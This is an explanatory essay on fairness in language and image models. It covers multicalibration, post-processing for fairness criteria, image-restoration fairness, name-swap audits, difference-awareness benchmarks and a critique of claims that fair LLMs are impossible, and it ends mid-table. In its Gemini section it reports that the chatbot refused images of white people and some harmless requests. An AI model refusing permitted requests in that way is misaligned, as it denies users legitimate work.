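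A language model's bias on one combination of attributes may not carry over to another. Boufaied, de Souza Santos and Barcomb (2026), in *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models*, gave six models multiple-choice questions about people described by race and gender, or by race and socioeconomic status. When the questions contained enough information to identify the right answer, the models were more accurate on race and socioeconomic status if that answer matched a stereotype, but five of the six were more accurate on race and gender if it contradicted one. A single correction for stereotyping could therefore help with one combination and hurt with the other. When a question did not contain enough information, the models mostly declined to pick anyone, which left few answers for comparing groups.

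### Multicalibration

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced multicalibration, which requires a score to be approximately calibrated on every group in a large collection. Among people in each group with score v, the share with a positive outcome must be within a tolerance α of v. The formal definition ignores a small fraction of each group, because few people may have a particular score. The collection could contain, for example, the groups defined by every combination of up to four attributes. The groups may overlap and need not involve sensitive attributes.

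Scores can be calibrated on a few large groups and still ignore differences within them, as the redlining example showed. A genetics company could give every Ashkenazi Jewish customer the group's average risk of Tay-Sachs, an inherited disease. Multicalibration rules this out if the collection of groups also includes smaller ones with different risks, such as Ashkenazi customers who have an affected relative.

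The algorithm can start from any score. It searches for a group and a score level where the score differs from the actual share of positives by more than the tolerance. It replaces those people's score with that share and repeats the search until no such gap remains.

Suppose a lender has equal numbers of younger and older applicants in the north and the south. The share who repay is 20% among younger northerners, 40% among older northerners, 60% among younger southerners and 80% among older southerners. Everyone starts with a score of 0.5, the tolerance is 0.05, and the collection contains only four groups: north, south, younger and older.

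| Correction | People corrected | New score | Fall in mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | North, scoring 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.0200 |
| 2 | South, scoring 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.0200 |
| 3 | Younger, scoring 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.0025 |
| 4 | Older, scoring 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.0025 |
| 5 | Younger, scoring 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.0025 |
| 6 | Older, scoring 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.0025 |

Here the algorithm finds the right rate for all four combinations, partly by luck, although the collection does not include them. If 70% of younger northerners and of older southerners repaid, and 30% of everyone else, a score of 0.5 would already be calibrated for both regions and both age groups. The algorithm would stop at once and leave a 20-point error in every combination. To prevent this, somebody has to add the combinations to the collection.

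The algorithm must stop eventually because each correction makes the scores more accurate. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, note that the mean squared error falls by the share of the population corrected times the square of the gap. Correcting one group can spoil another group's calibration, but the error never rises, so the algorithm cannot repeat a cycle of corrections forever. If each correction covers at least 1% of the population and closes a gap of at least 5 percentage points, the error falls by at least 0.000025 each time, so an error that starts at 0.25 allows at most 10,000 corrections. Because corrections reduce the error, multicalibration usually lowers accuracy only slightly, if at all.

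With a limited sample, some of the gaps will be due to chance. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that the number of labelled examples required grows with the logarithm of the number of groups, so a million groups need only about twice as many examples as a thousand. Their formula depends much more on the tolerance and the size of the smallest group. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points and groups that each make up at least 10% of the population, those two terms contribute a factor of about 450 million. The formula is a worst-case bound, so it is a better guide to how the requirement grows than to how much data a real user needs.

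### Why balance does not follow

Scores can be calibrated on many groups at once because the requirements never conflict. The most accurate score that can be computed from people's records is calibrated on every group the records identify, and each correction moves the scores closer to that score.

Such a score still generally violates error-rate balance when base rates differ, as it does with only two groups. In the lending example, applicants who do not repay have an average final score of 0.29 in the north and 0.67 in the south.

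Decisions can still have equal error rates in many groups at once, for instance if people are accepted at random. But when groups have different distributions of risk, each group adds a requirement that can make the decisions less accurate.

### One set of scores, several fairness criteria

A multicalibrated score can support decisions that meet different fairness criteria. *Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness* (Globus-Harris, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) shows how to do this by post-processing, which changes a finished model's scores or thresholds without retraining it. The method needs no further data on outcomes.

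Suppose a company supplies employers with scores that estimate each applicant's chance of succeeding in a job. Groups A and B have 1,000 applicants each, with base rates of 50% and 30%, and the scores are calibrated in both.

| Score | Applicants in A | Applicants in B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 300 | 50 |
| 0.6 | 200 | 100 |
| 0.4 | 200 | 150 |
| 0.2 | 300 | 700 |

An employer can estimate error rates from these counts without waiting to see how anyone performs. Since the scores are calibrated, about 60 of the 300 people in group A who score 0.8 will not succeed. Adding up these figures across all scores gives 500 people in group A and 700 in group B who will not succeed. The same calculation for just the accepted applicants gives the number of false positives.

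The next table shows the most accurate rule for each of three employers. One imposes no fairness criterion, one wants equal false positive rates, and one wants demographic parity.

| | No criterion | Equal false positive rates | Demographic parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted in A | 0.6 and above | 0.8, and a random half of those at 0.6 | 0.8 only |
| Accepted in B | 0.6 and above | 0.4 and above | 0.4 and above |
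| Share accepted, A and B | 50% and 15% | 40% and 30% | 30% and 30% |
| False positive rate, A and B | 28% and 7% | 20% and 20% | 12% and 20% |
| False negative rate, A and B | 28% and 67% | 40% and 47% | 52% and 47% |
| Positive predictive value, A and B | 72% and 67% | 75% and 53% | 80% and 53% |
| Overall error | 26.5% | 29% | 30% |

The impossibility theorems still apply to every column. The scores are calibrated but unbalanced, since applicants who would not succeed average 0.38 in group A and 0.26 in group B. Neither fairness rule equalises the positive predictive values, and each violates the criterion that the other employer chose. So every employer has to leave some criterion unmet, but the company does not have to choose which one for all of them. If the company had supplied only the decisions that satisfy demographic parity, the employer who wanted equal false positive rates could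 not have told which rejected members of group A had scored 0.6.

Globus-Harris and colleagues prove that a threshold rule is still best when groups overlap. For equal false positive rates, the threshold is normally (1 + t)/(2 + t), where t is an adjustment that depends on which groups a person belongs to. Each group has one parameter, λ, which adds λ(1 − β) to t for members and subtracts λβ for everyone else, where β is the group's share of all people with a negative outcome. Ten overlapping groups therefore need only ten parameters, although they can form up to 1,024 combinations. In the example, t is 0.5 for group A and about −0.36 for group B, so the thresholds are 0.6 and 0.39. Members of group A who score 0.6 are exactly on the threshold, so the employer picks among them at random.

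The method also covers false negative rates, overall error rates and demographic parity, but not predictive parity. Xian and Zhao (2024) explain in *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* that their similar method does not cover predictive parity either, because it controls how often each group receives a decision, while predictive parity concerns the outcomes of people who have already received one.

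Users can also differ in how bad they consider each kind of error. Globus-Harris and colleagues build on work by Gopalan and colleagues, who showed that one multicalibrated predictor can serve many objectives and called it an omnipredictor. For example, if a bad hire is three times as bad for an employer as missing a good one, the employer can accept only applicants who score above 0.75.

The formal guarantee is weaker than the example suggests. Globus-Harris and colleagues compare their classifier with the best fair one in a chosen class of models, and require the score to be multicalibrated both on the groups and on sets of people derived from those models. With tolerance α, the extra error is then at most 5α + 4√α. This allows up to 45 extra errors per 100 people at a tolerance of 0.01, and about 4 at a tolerance of 0.0001.

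Their experiment on Pennsylvania census data is more encouraging. They used an ordinary decision-tree model, without multicalibrating it, and overlapping groups based on race and gender. The adjusted classifier had an error rate of 19.9%, and its largest gap in false positive rates was 0.0098, just under the limit of 0.01. But the method multiplies each group's gap by the share of the population that is both in the group and negative, so small minorities get much less protection than one might infer from the 0.0098 figure. If that share is 5%, a limit of 0.01 allows the group's false positive rate to differ from the overall rate by up to 20 percentage points.

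### What users of a language model have

The table gives a rough assessment of who can meet the method's four requirements when a general-purpose language model produces the scores.

| Requirement | Developer | Organisation making many decisions | Person using a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores, not just decisions | Yes | Usually | Sometimes |
| Unlabelled data from the population served | Rarely | Yes | No |
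| Groups named in advance, with known members | Rarely | Sometimes | Rarely |
| Scores calibrated to the outcome in question | Rarely | Only with data on outcomes | No |

A bank or hospital that uses a model on thousands of cases comes closest, since it can usually obtain scores and has data on the people it serves. It usually cannot retrain the model, but *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) points out that post-processing suits this situation because it needs only the model's outputs.

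Group membership is more difficult because many organisations do not record race or religion, and using it may be illegal. Globus-Harris and colleagues note that American lenders may not use race directly in lending decisions but may use it to design and audit the decision process. Xian and Zhao partly solve this problem by replacing each person's group with a predicted probability of belonging to it. They prove an upper limit on the remaining unfairness that depends on the multicalibration error of those predictions. For equal error rates, the method must predict group and outcome together, which still requires a sample that records both.

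Globus-Harris and colleagues assume a predictor trained on the outcome that matters to the user. The biggest obstacle is that a general-purpose model has not learned to predict that outcome, such as whether a particular bank's customers repay. Its raw scores can be badly miscalibrated, as Cruz and colleagues found with census data, so the bank has to collect outcome data and calibrate the scores before it can use the method. The bank can then change the fairness criterion, the tolerance or the thresholds without new outcome data.

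The bank can also adapt to some changes in its customers. If more applicants score 0.8 next year, it only needs to recount them. But if the repayment rate among people who score 0.8 falls to 60%, the bank needs new data on outcomes. A different task also needs a new calibrated score, so reusing a score in this way does not avoid Lechner and colleagues' theorem about two tasks.

### Tests on language models

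Recent studies have successfully multicalibrated language models' scores, though not for decisions about people. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) studies a model that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Such models tend to favour answers because of their position, their length or the family of model that wrote them. The researchers corrected the model's stated confidence using human preferences and a numerical summary of each pair of answers. Across five datasets, the median calibration error fell by about 64% for groups based on position, 60% for length and 46% for model family. Accuracy rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points.

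The correction worked without anyone naming the groups, but naming them reduced the error for length by a further 32% on average. This supports choosing the important groups in advance rather than relying on an algorithm to find them. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* warns that lower calibration error within groups does not guarantee fairness, partly because the method may miss groups that are absent from the calibration data.

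Fedorova and colleagues predicted whether answers from Qwen3-8B were correct, and found prediction errors that cancelled out much as they do in fairness gerrymandering. They first multicalibrated the scores by topic. Among answers about computer security with scores between 70% and 80%, the average score was 76.1% and 74.7% of the answers were correct. But within this group, only 50.0% of answers were correct when the model's written reasoning included several plausible answers, compared with 90.6% of the rest.

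Adding groups based on the reasoning reduced the mean squared error by 4.5% to 15.0% on four benchmarks, but most of the total improvement came from ordinary calibration. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the error fell from 0.233 to 0.137 with ordinary calibration, then to 0.127 with groups based on topic and 0.112 with groups based on topic and reasoning. Each predictor worked best on the benchmark whose data was used to calibrate it.

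The most direct evidence on decisions about people comes from Xian and colleagues, who post-processed the outputs of GPT-4o and three open-weight models. They asked each model to predict both the outcome and the person's group, then used those predictions to pursue several fairness criteria, including demographic parity and equalized odds. Before adjustment, the most accurate classifiers had large equalized-odds gaps, about 22 points on the COMPAS data and 32 points on census income data. At a given level of unfairness, the adjusted classifiers were generally more accurate than a mixture of the unadjusted classifier and a constant answer.

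Xian and colleagues used 2,000 to 20,000 labelled examples for training, depending on the dataset. In a separate test on income data, their approach beat training on the original features when there were fewer than about 1,000 training examples. But that test also used 5,000 labelled examples to choose among the resulting classifiers, so the approach may not suit organisations with little labelled data.

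The models' outputs identified a person's sex from a written biography with a balanced accuracy of 99.6%, but race in the COMPAS data with only 65.6%. Including the predicted race did not improve the COMPAS results. In a dataset of online comments, each comment could mention any of five religions, which made 31 combinations possible. Xian and colleagues gave rare combinations less weight when measuring unfairness, because too few comments mentioned several religions to give reliable error rates.

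## Fairness when the output is text or an image

People use general-purpose models mostly to produce letters, answers and pictures, not to score other people. If two people each ask a chatbot for a cover letter, calibration has no direct meaning, because a letter is not a probability that can be checked against later events. Error-rate balance has no direct meaning either, because a letter is neither a false positive nor a false negative. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) make the same point about demographic parity, which applies only to classification decisions.

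An evaluator could define an outcome, such as whether a cover letter led to an interview, and compare how often it occurs in each group. But what counts as a good result may also differ from person to person. Every loan applicant wants the loan, whereas a nurse and an electrician need different cover letters, and portraits of two people should look different.

The theorems of 2016 and 2017 therefore do not apply to most generated text and images, but similar conflicts appear once someone defines a fair output.

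### Restoring a blurred picture

Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*, study programs that turn a blurred picture into a sharp one. This task has a true answer, the original picture, but the good result is different for each person. One such program, PULSE, had turned a blurred photograph of Barack Obama into a picture of a white man. Jalal and colleagues define three criteria:

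- **Equal accuracy** holds when the same share of each group's members come out looking like members of that group.
- **Proportional representation** holds when each group makes up the same share of the outputs as of the originals.
- **Conditional proportional representation** holds when this is also true for every possible blurred picture. If 30% of the people whose photographs blur to a particular image are Black, then 30% of the outputs for that image show Black people.

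Their own name for equal accuracy is "representation demographic parity", but it is closer to error-rate balance. The conditional criterion resembles calibration, because it matches the frequency of an output to the frequency of the truth among cases that look the same. ("Representation" here means how a picture portrays people, not the features a model computes.)

The first two criteria conflict when one group is larger than the other. Suppose group A makes up 80% of the people and group B 20%, and the program turns some members of each group into members of the other. The proportions stay the same only if as many people cross from A to B as from B to A. Let e be the share of the whole population that crosses in each direction. The error rate is then e/0.8 in group A and e/0.2 in group B, which are equal only if e is zero. If e is 0.04, the program gets 5% of group A wrong and 20% of group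 B.

This is Chouldechova's identity in a new setting. If we count membership in group A as the positive outcome, proportional output produces as many false positives as false negatives. The false positive rate therefore equals the false negative rate multiplied by the odds of belonging to group A, which are four to one here.

With more than two groups, the two criteria must conflict if one group makes up over half the population and the program sometimes confuses it with the others. At equal error rates, more people would be wrongly moved out of the majority group than into it, even if every error in the other groups moved someone into it. Without a majority, both criteria can hold. In groups of 40%, 30% and 30%, for example, the errors can balance so that each group's share stays the same.

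### Groupings that overlap

Equal accuracy also depends on how we divide people into groups. Suppose a program is 90% accurate for white people, South Asians and East Asians, and that it reconstructs 4% of each Asian group as the other. If South and East Asians count as one group, those 4% are no longer errors, so accuracy is 94% for Asians and still 90% for white people. The program therefore satisfies equal accuracy under the finer grouping but not the coarser one. It can satisfy equal accuracy under both groupings only if it never confuses South Asians with East Asians. Jalal and colleagues also prove that only perfect reconstruction satisfies equal accuracy for every possible grouping.

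The conditional criterion avoids this problem. Posterior sampling takes the blurred picture and draws an output at random, choosing each possible original with the probability that it is the true one. If there is a 30% chance that the original shows a Black person, 30% of the outputs will show Black people. The same holds for any other set of pictures, so the method meets the criterion for every grouping at once, without anyone having to name the groups. Jalal and colleagues prove that no other method does. The errors also balance, with originals in A producing outputs in B as often as the reverse, because for a given blurred picture the original and the output are independent draws from the same distribution.

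A program that always chooses the most likely original, by contrast, may never produce a cat. Suppose 80% of the original pictures show dogs and 20% show cats, and a cat is never more than twice as likely as a dog to result in a given blurred picture. Every blurred picture then has at least a two-thirds chance of showing a dog, so the most accurate program always produces a dog.

Jalal and colleagues tested this with an image model they had trained on 80% dogs and 20% cats. They shrank 500 pictures of dogs and 125 of cats to between 1 and 64 pixels, then restored them with PULSE and with posterior sampling. They counted how many of the restored pictures showed the other species.

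| Size of the shrunken picture | PULSE, errors on cats and dogs | Posterior sampling, errors on cats and dogs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 pixel | 90% and 12% | 82% and 21% |
| 2 × 2 pixels | 83% and 9% | 78% and 16% |
| 4 × 4 pixels | 88% and 5% | 75% and 22% |
| 8 × 8 pixels | 81% and 2% | 56% and 12% |

When 80% of the training images were cats instead, PULSE turned nearly all the dogs into cats. Posterior sampling made similar numbers of errors in each direction (70 cats and 59 dogs at the largest size), so it got a much larger share of the smaller group wrong. A single pixel contains almost no information, so posterior sampling was close to guessing "dog" 80% of the time, which gets 20% of dogs and 80% of cats wrong.

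Posterior sampling also made more errors in total than PULSE at every size. A user who wants equal accuracy can instead sample as if the two groups were equally large, but this requires specifying the groups and overrepresents cats in the output.

The other limitation matters more for a general-purpose model. Jalal and colleagues tested on pictures with the same proportions as the training data. Posterior sampling works for any grouping when those proportions match. But if a model had learned from 80% dogs and its users sent equal numbers of cats and dogs, its output would lean towards dogs instead of being proportional.

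### Correct proportions and unequal quality

A model can produce the right number of pictures of each group and still make worse pictures of one of them. Vérine, Pinot and Le Bronnec (2026), in *Equalized Generative Treatment*, show that most earlier definitions of fairness for generative models overlook this difference in quality. Those definitions require only that each group's share of the output match its share of the real population, or that all groups' shares be equal.

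Vérine and colleagues measure quality as the distance between the distributions of real examples and the model's output. Their theorem covers groups of equal size, where one model can satisfy both definitions. Even then, one group's distance can exceed every other group's by almost as much as the model's overall distance. In their example with two groups, the overall distance is 1, but the group distances are 0.02 and 1.98.

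The paper describes such a model as "arbitrarily worse" on one group, which is too strong. When the proportions are right, the overall distance is the average of the groups' distances, weighted by group size. A model that is good overall can therefore be very bad only for a small group. For a group that makes up 1% of the population, the distance can be up to 100 times the overall distance.

Vérine and colleagues also measured the problem in existing models, after correcting the proportions of men and women. They used precision, the share of outputs that resemble real examples, and recall, the share of real examples that the model's output covers. For pictures of faces, the gaps between men and women were at most 3.2 percentage points in precision and 7.7 in recall. For short biographies from small Llama and Gemma models, the gaps reached 25 points in precision and 15 in recall. In most cases,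 precision was higher for women and recall was higher for men, so the output about women was more realistic but less varied.

The proposed criterion, equalized generative treatment, requires the distance to be about the same for every group. To get closer to this, Vérine and colleagues trained each model on whichever group it was reproducing worst. In one face model, the recall gap fell from 4.2 points to 0.2, but recall for the better-served group also fell, from 91.7% to 86.6%. The gains for biographies were small. In the model with the largest gaps, the precision gap fell from 25 points to 22.

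The criterion makes results worse for the better-served group because, if every group must have the same distance, none can do better than the group that is hardest to reproduce. As with Than's theorem on error rates, the conflict is between equality and overall quality rather than between two kinds of equality.

### Comparing answers across users

Chatbot answers usually have no original to compare them with, so researchers send the same request under different names and compare the answers, much as name-swap audits do with decisions.

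*Equitable Intelligence in Practice* (Wang, Clark and Peña, 2026) tested whether three small open models, acting as librarians, answered emails differently depending on the sender's name. Each model wrote 2,500 replies for university libraries and 2,500 for public libraries. The researchers trained classifiers to guess the sender's sex, or which of six racial and ethnic groups the name suggested, from the 50 most common content words in the replies. If the replies do not depend on the name, the guesses should be no better than chance.

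For race, none of the 18 tests beat chance by a statistically significant amount. For sex, only Llama 3.1 8B's replies for university libraries gave a detectable signal, and the best classifier guessed the sender's sex correctly 55.8% of the time. This was mainly because the model greeted the sender with "Dear" and their name in 66% of replies to women and 48% of replies to men.

These numbers also show that the test can miss differences. Someone who guessed "woman" whenever a reply contained that greeting would have been right about 59% of the time, more often than any of the three classifiers. The result for race is even weaker, because only the surname carried information about race, and the researchers assigned racial groups according to census proportions. Two senders called Smith could therefore belong to different groups, and no model could have told them apart.

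The researchers acknowledge that the audit, which compares words, cannot detect whether one group got less accurate or less useful answers. Its results are therefore hard to compare with those of earlier studies of human librarians. In a 2006 study, librarians gave less complete and less courteous replies to emails signed with African American or Arab-sounding names.

In 2024, Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI studied the quality of ChatGPT's answers as well as their wording. They replayed the first message of real conversations as if the user had a different name, using six models that are now old. They used a language model to check whether each pair of answers fitted a harmful stereotype, such as advising John to become a doctor and Mary to become a nurse. Because answers vary at random, they subtracted the rate of pairs that reversed the stereotype from the rate of pairs that fitted it.

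OpenAI's study found no significant differences in response quality by gender or race. It compared responses to the same request from users with different names, and harmful gender stereotypes appeared in fewer than 0.1% of pairs for ordinary English requests. The rate was highest for open-ended tasks, and GPT-3.5 Turbo exceeded 2% when writing stories. In a comparison of four models, these biases were 3 to 12 times as large before reinforcement learning, the final stage of training. Human raters largely agreed with the language model that judged the responses for gender bias, but agreed less on race, so the findings on race are less reliable. OpenAI notes that the study covered mainly English conversations and common American names, and that not everyone tells a chatbot their name.

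OpenAI still used a version of this test in 2026, for GPT-5.6. It contains over 600 requests that had produced high rates of bias in GPT-4o mini, and OpenAI divides the result by ten to estimate the bias in ordinary use. Because the requests were chosen based on an older model's failures, the test may miss new kinds of bias. Measured bias also depends on the type of writing. *Fairness Failure in Generative Models is an Evaluation Problem* (Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth, 2026) reports that one model exceeded a 5% limit on stereotyped words for every group when it continued stories, but for no group when it wrote personnel memos.

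### Whether the answer should depend on the user

All these tests treat identical answers as the ideal. Eloundou and colleagues argue that a name is not a reliable guide to a person's gender or race, which is a reason to ignore it, but that using it might give the average user a more helpful answer.

"First-Person Fairness in Chatbots" gives the example of a request for five simple projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. ChatGPT's choice of meaning varied with the user's name. Suppose that, among people who send this request, 70% of men mean engineering and 70% of women mean education. A model that ignores names and always assumes engineering is right for 70% of men and 30% of women. A model that uses names to guess gender is right for 70% of both, but it gives education projects to the 30% of women who wanted engineering ones because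 of their gender, which reinforces a stereotype. Identical treatment and equal usefulness therefore conflict if the model has to choose one meaning.

But a chatbot can avoid the choice by asking what the user means or offering projects of both kinds. Either response is right for everyone and does not depend on the name. A lender has no equivalent option, because it must either approve a loan or refuse it. Some conflicts are therefore easier to avoid in text than in decisions, though avoiding them requires a longer answer or an extra question.

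### When groups should get different answers

In other cases the facts differ between groups, so the same answer for everyone would be wrong. The US military draft applies only to men. A shop that bans headwear can forbid an employee to wear a baseball cap, but it may have to allow a hijab. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 fairness tests for language models and found that 32 assume that a fair model treats all groups the same.

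They wrote 16,000 multiple-choice questions in eight sets. In half of each set, the right answer treats two groups differently, and in the other half it treats them alike. This restores something that free text lacks, a correct answer, so it is possible to calculate two rates:

- **Difference awareness** is the share of questions requiring a distinction on which the model picks the right group.
- **Contextual awareness** divides the number of those correct distinctions by the same number plus the distinctions the model draws where it should draw none.

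Of the ten models that Wang and colleagues tested in late 2024, GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B did best on older fairness tests, scoring at least 0.95 out of 1, but they seldom scored above 0.75 on the new tests. More capable models had better contextual awareness but not better difference awareness.

Telling a model to be unbiased lowered its difference awareness in nearly every case. A model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would then answer that neither sex was. Telling it to pay more attention to differences raised its difference awareness, but also led it to draw more distinctions where none was warranted. This trade-off is not an impossibility theorem, because a model that distinguished between groups exactly when warranted would score 1 on both measures. Models more capable than those of 2024 may come closer to that.

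Four of the eight sets concern facts, such as which religious groups face persecution in a country. The other four depend on values, so the "right" answer is open to dispute. One of these asks whether more effort should be made to recruit members of a particular group into an occupation. Someone who opposes affirmative action would mark those answers differently and could reach the opposite conclusion about which model is fairer. Wang and colleagues accept this and advise users to choose the sets that match their purposes and values instead of averaging all eight.

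### The Gemini images

A single rule failed badly in Google's Gemini chatbot in February 2024, three weeks after the chatbot began generating images of people. Gizmodo (2024) reported that Gemini produced images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings and apparently refused to generate images of white people. Google paused the feature after a surge of complaints (Morris, 2024).

Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, explained the failure in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). He wrote that someone who asks for a picture of football players may want to see a range of people, but someone who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, should get what they asked for. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range".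 The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

No theorem made these failures unavoidable. Equal shares and accurate proportions conflict in any single request where the real groups differ in size, but Google could have used equal shares for football players and accurate proportions for German soldiers in 1943. The difficulty was recognising which criterion suited each request. Wang and colleagues report the same failure in text, giving the example of Claude answering that military fitness requirements are the same for men and women.

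Requests for pictures of chief executives are harder, because people disagree about what a fair answer would be. Suppose that 10% of a country's chief executives are women. Showing women in 10% of the pictures would be accurate but would reinforce the impression that the job belongs to men. Showing women in half of them would avoid that impression but misrepresent who holds the job now. Accuracy also depends on which country's executives the pictures are meant to match.

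The purpose of the picture would often settle the question. An illustration for a report on who runs companies today should probably match the real proportions, but there is good reason for a poster encouraging students to consider business careers to depart from them. However, a user who asks for "a chief executive" may not mention the purpose or the country, and any default the developer chooses will then be wrong for some users.

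## The argument that no general-purpose model can be fair, and what can be shown instead

A default that is wrong for some users does not make a model unfair in all its uses, but Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) came close to that conclusion. In *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, they reviewed the main technical definitions of fairness and claimed that a large language model (LLM) "cannot achieve fairness even on a single non-trivial metric". This would be a much stronger result than the theorems of 2016 and 2017, which rule out only certain combinations of criteria.

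The paper supports this claim with examples and other researchers' results rather than a proof, so the claim is not a theorem. In the version published in 2025, Anthis and colleagues argue that each framework they examined either does not logically extend to general-purpose models or is infeasible in practice. That leaves open whether a new framework could avoid the problem. The argument has five main premises, and some are much stronger than others.

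### Sensitive attributes in text

"Fairness through unawareness" means leaving sensitive attributes out of a model's input. Anthis and colleagues argue that this is impossible with ordinary language. In one of their examples, Alice grew up in Portugal, so she had an easy time on a trip to South America. Deleting "Portugal" makes the sentence ungrammatical, and replacing it with "a country" hides the likely reason the trip was easy, which is that Alice speaks Portuguese, the language of Brazil. Gender is also hard to remove from text in languages such as Spanish and German, where nouns have grammatical gender.

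The premise is largely true, and models can often infer what someone has deleted, but it has little bearing on whether a model is fair. Anthis and colleagues define unawareness as a property of a model's input, while much of their argument concerns the text the model learned from. A lender that gave a language model only an applicant's income and payment history would meet the definition, even though the training text was full of references to gender. Unawareness would not guarantee equal error rates or calibration, and Anthis and colleagues note that it is widely considered naive.

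### Fairness to the people who supply the content

Search engines and recommendation services affect the producers of content as well as its users. A common criterion of fairness to producers is equal exposure, sometimes adjusted for the relevance of their content. The criterion still works when someone asks a chatbot for coffee shops in San Francisco, because an evaluator can count how often each shop appears. But if someone asks how coffee beans are roasted, the chatbot may draw its answer from several websites without sending the user to any of them. Anthis and colleagues conclude that language models can make this kind of fairness obsolete.

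The websites technically get equal exposure, since they all get none. The criterion fails because it doesn't measure what people object to, which is that the developer benefits from others' work. Anthis and colleagues suggest counting the developer as another stakeholder, one that takes all the benefit from the producers. This describes the objection better, but it also turns it into an objection to how a company designs its product. A developer could link to its sources or pay for them, and an evaluator could then compare the links or payments that different producers receive.

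### How the settings multiply

A court's risk tool serves one jurisdiction, while people use a language model almost everywhere. Anthis and colleagues cite a theorem by Lechner and colleagues that no useful rule satisfies demographic parity in every population. They add that a language model has no identifiable base population, because its training text is not a database of people.

The theorem is sound, but the point about training text seems mistaken, because group criteria compare rates among the people a system scores, not among the people described in its training data.

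The claim about "a single non-trivial metric" is therefore true only if the model must meet the metric in every population. In one known population, a user with suitable data can often meet a single metric, at least approximately, by adjusting the model's scores.

Individual fairness and counterfactual fairness, which do not compare group averages, raise a similar problem. Individual fairness requires a system to treat similar people similarly, so someone has to define similarity for each task. Counterfactual fairness requires that a person would have received the same output had they belonged to a different group, so someone has to decide what else about that person would have been different. Anthis and colleagues doubt that anyone could make these choices for every context. That seems right, but a lender only needs to make these choices for loans.

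The number of settings also grows quickly. Suppose a model performs 20 tasks in 10 populations, and 8 sensitive attributes matter in each. That makes 1,600 settings of use, or 7,200 if evaluators also check every pair of attributes.

Testing them all would require a lot of data. If a tool flags about 20% of people with a negative outcome, it takes about 3,000 such people in each group to measure a gap in false positive rates to within 2 percentage points. Testers can use the same people for several attributes, but 20 tasks in 10 populations would still need 200 datasets and about 1.2 million people. If each test had a 5% false alarm rate, even a model with no gaps would fail about 80 of the 1,600 tests by chance.

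A guarantee for every setting is also much harder to meet than a good overall record. A model with a 99% chance of passing in each of 1,600 settings, independently of the others, would pass in 1,584 on average, but its chance of passing in all of them would be about one in ten million. Real settings are not independent, so the true chance could be much higher. Even so, a model can fail the universal test and still be acceptable in nearly every use.

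### Information that one use needs and another should ignore

A lender may want a model to disregard gender, but someone editing an email about a workplace dispute may need the model to understand gender. Sex and pregnancy can be essential to medical decisions. Anthis and colleagues argue that removing information for one use will therefore damage other uses, and that removing every attribute that could be sensitive in any context would leave the model with little useful information.

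*Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, by Raman, Shen and colleagues, supports this with the example of finding old clauses in American property deeds that barred people of certain races from owning or occupying a home. A model trained to avoid racially discriminatory language might be useless for finding these clauses.

Anthis and colleagues say that making a model fair would require parameter changes that take effect only in particular contexts, and that current methods such as fine-tuning cannot make such precise changes. But many adjustments leave the parameters alone. A bank can change the threshold it applies to the model's scores without affecting how the model writes emails. The limits of fine-tuning are therefore a good argument against permanently removing information from a model, but a weak one against correcting each use separately.

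### Fair parts and unfair wholes

People often combine models, for example by having one model screen applications and another rank those that remain. Anthis and colleagues argue that a fairness guarantee for each model would not cover the combination. They rely on Dwork and Ilvento's *Fairness Under Composition* (2018), which proves several results of this kind.

In one of Dwork and Ilvento's examples, people face the same rule twice. Suppose two colleges use the same admissions rule but decide independently, and every student applies to both. Half of group A have strong records and half have weak ones, while everyone in group B has a medium record.

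| | Accepted by one given college | Accepted by at least one of two |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, strong records | 100% | 100% |
| Group A, weak records | 50% | 75% |
| Group A, average | 75% | 87.5% |
| Group B, medium records | 75% | 93.75% |

Each college satisfies demographic parity, but group B's students are 6.25 percentage points more likely than group A's to get into at least one. Applying to a second college doesn't help students who were already certain of a place at the first, so group A, whose students' chances vary more, gains less from it.

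This gap is not obviously unfair. Dwork and Ilvento call the failure a technicality, because the students' chances are closer together after two applications than after one. The colleges could avoid the gap by treating all students alike, but they would have to ignore useful information about group A.

At lower acceptance rates, combining decisions can push people's chances further apart. If one student has a 20% chance at each of two colleges and another has a 10% chance at each, their chances of getting at least one place are 36% and 19%. The gap grows from 10 to 17 percentage points. If the difference in their qualifications justifies a gap of at most 10 points, the system as a whole is unfair to the weaker student, even though each college is fair.

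Dwork and Ilvento also prove that this does not always happen. If a set of colleges is fair as a whole and gives every student at least a 50% chance of a place, adding another fair college that also gives each student at least a 50% chance keeps the system fair.

A designer can sometimes repair an unfair combination too. Suppose a website has room for one advertisement. A jobs advertiser bids half the time for each of two equally qualified people. A household goods advertiser bids 80% of the time for the first person and 20% of the time for the second, and always wins when both advertisers bid. The job advertisement then reaches the first person 10% of the time and the second 40% of the time. If the website instead tosses a coin to choose an advertiser before either bids, each person sees the job advertisement 25% of the time, but the space is empty more often.

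"Fairness does not compose", as Anthis and colleagues put it, therefore means that a system made of fair parts can still be unfair, though it need not be. Dwork and Ilvento draw the more useful lesson that tests of individual components cannot safely establish whether the whole system is fair or unfair.

### What the premises establish

The table separates what researchers have proved from what is expensive and from what has no meaning until someone makes a choice.

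| Premise | Proved | Costly | Undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes in text | – | Removing every clue from the text | – |
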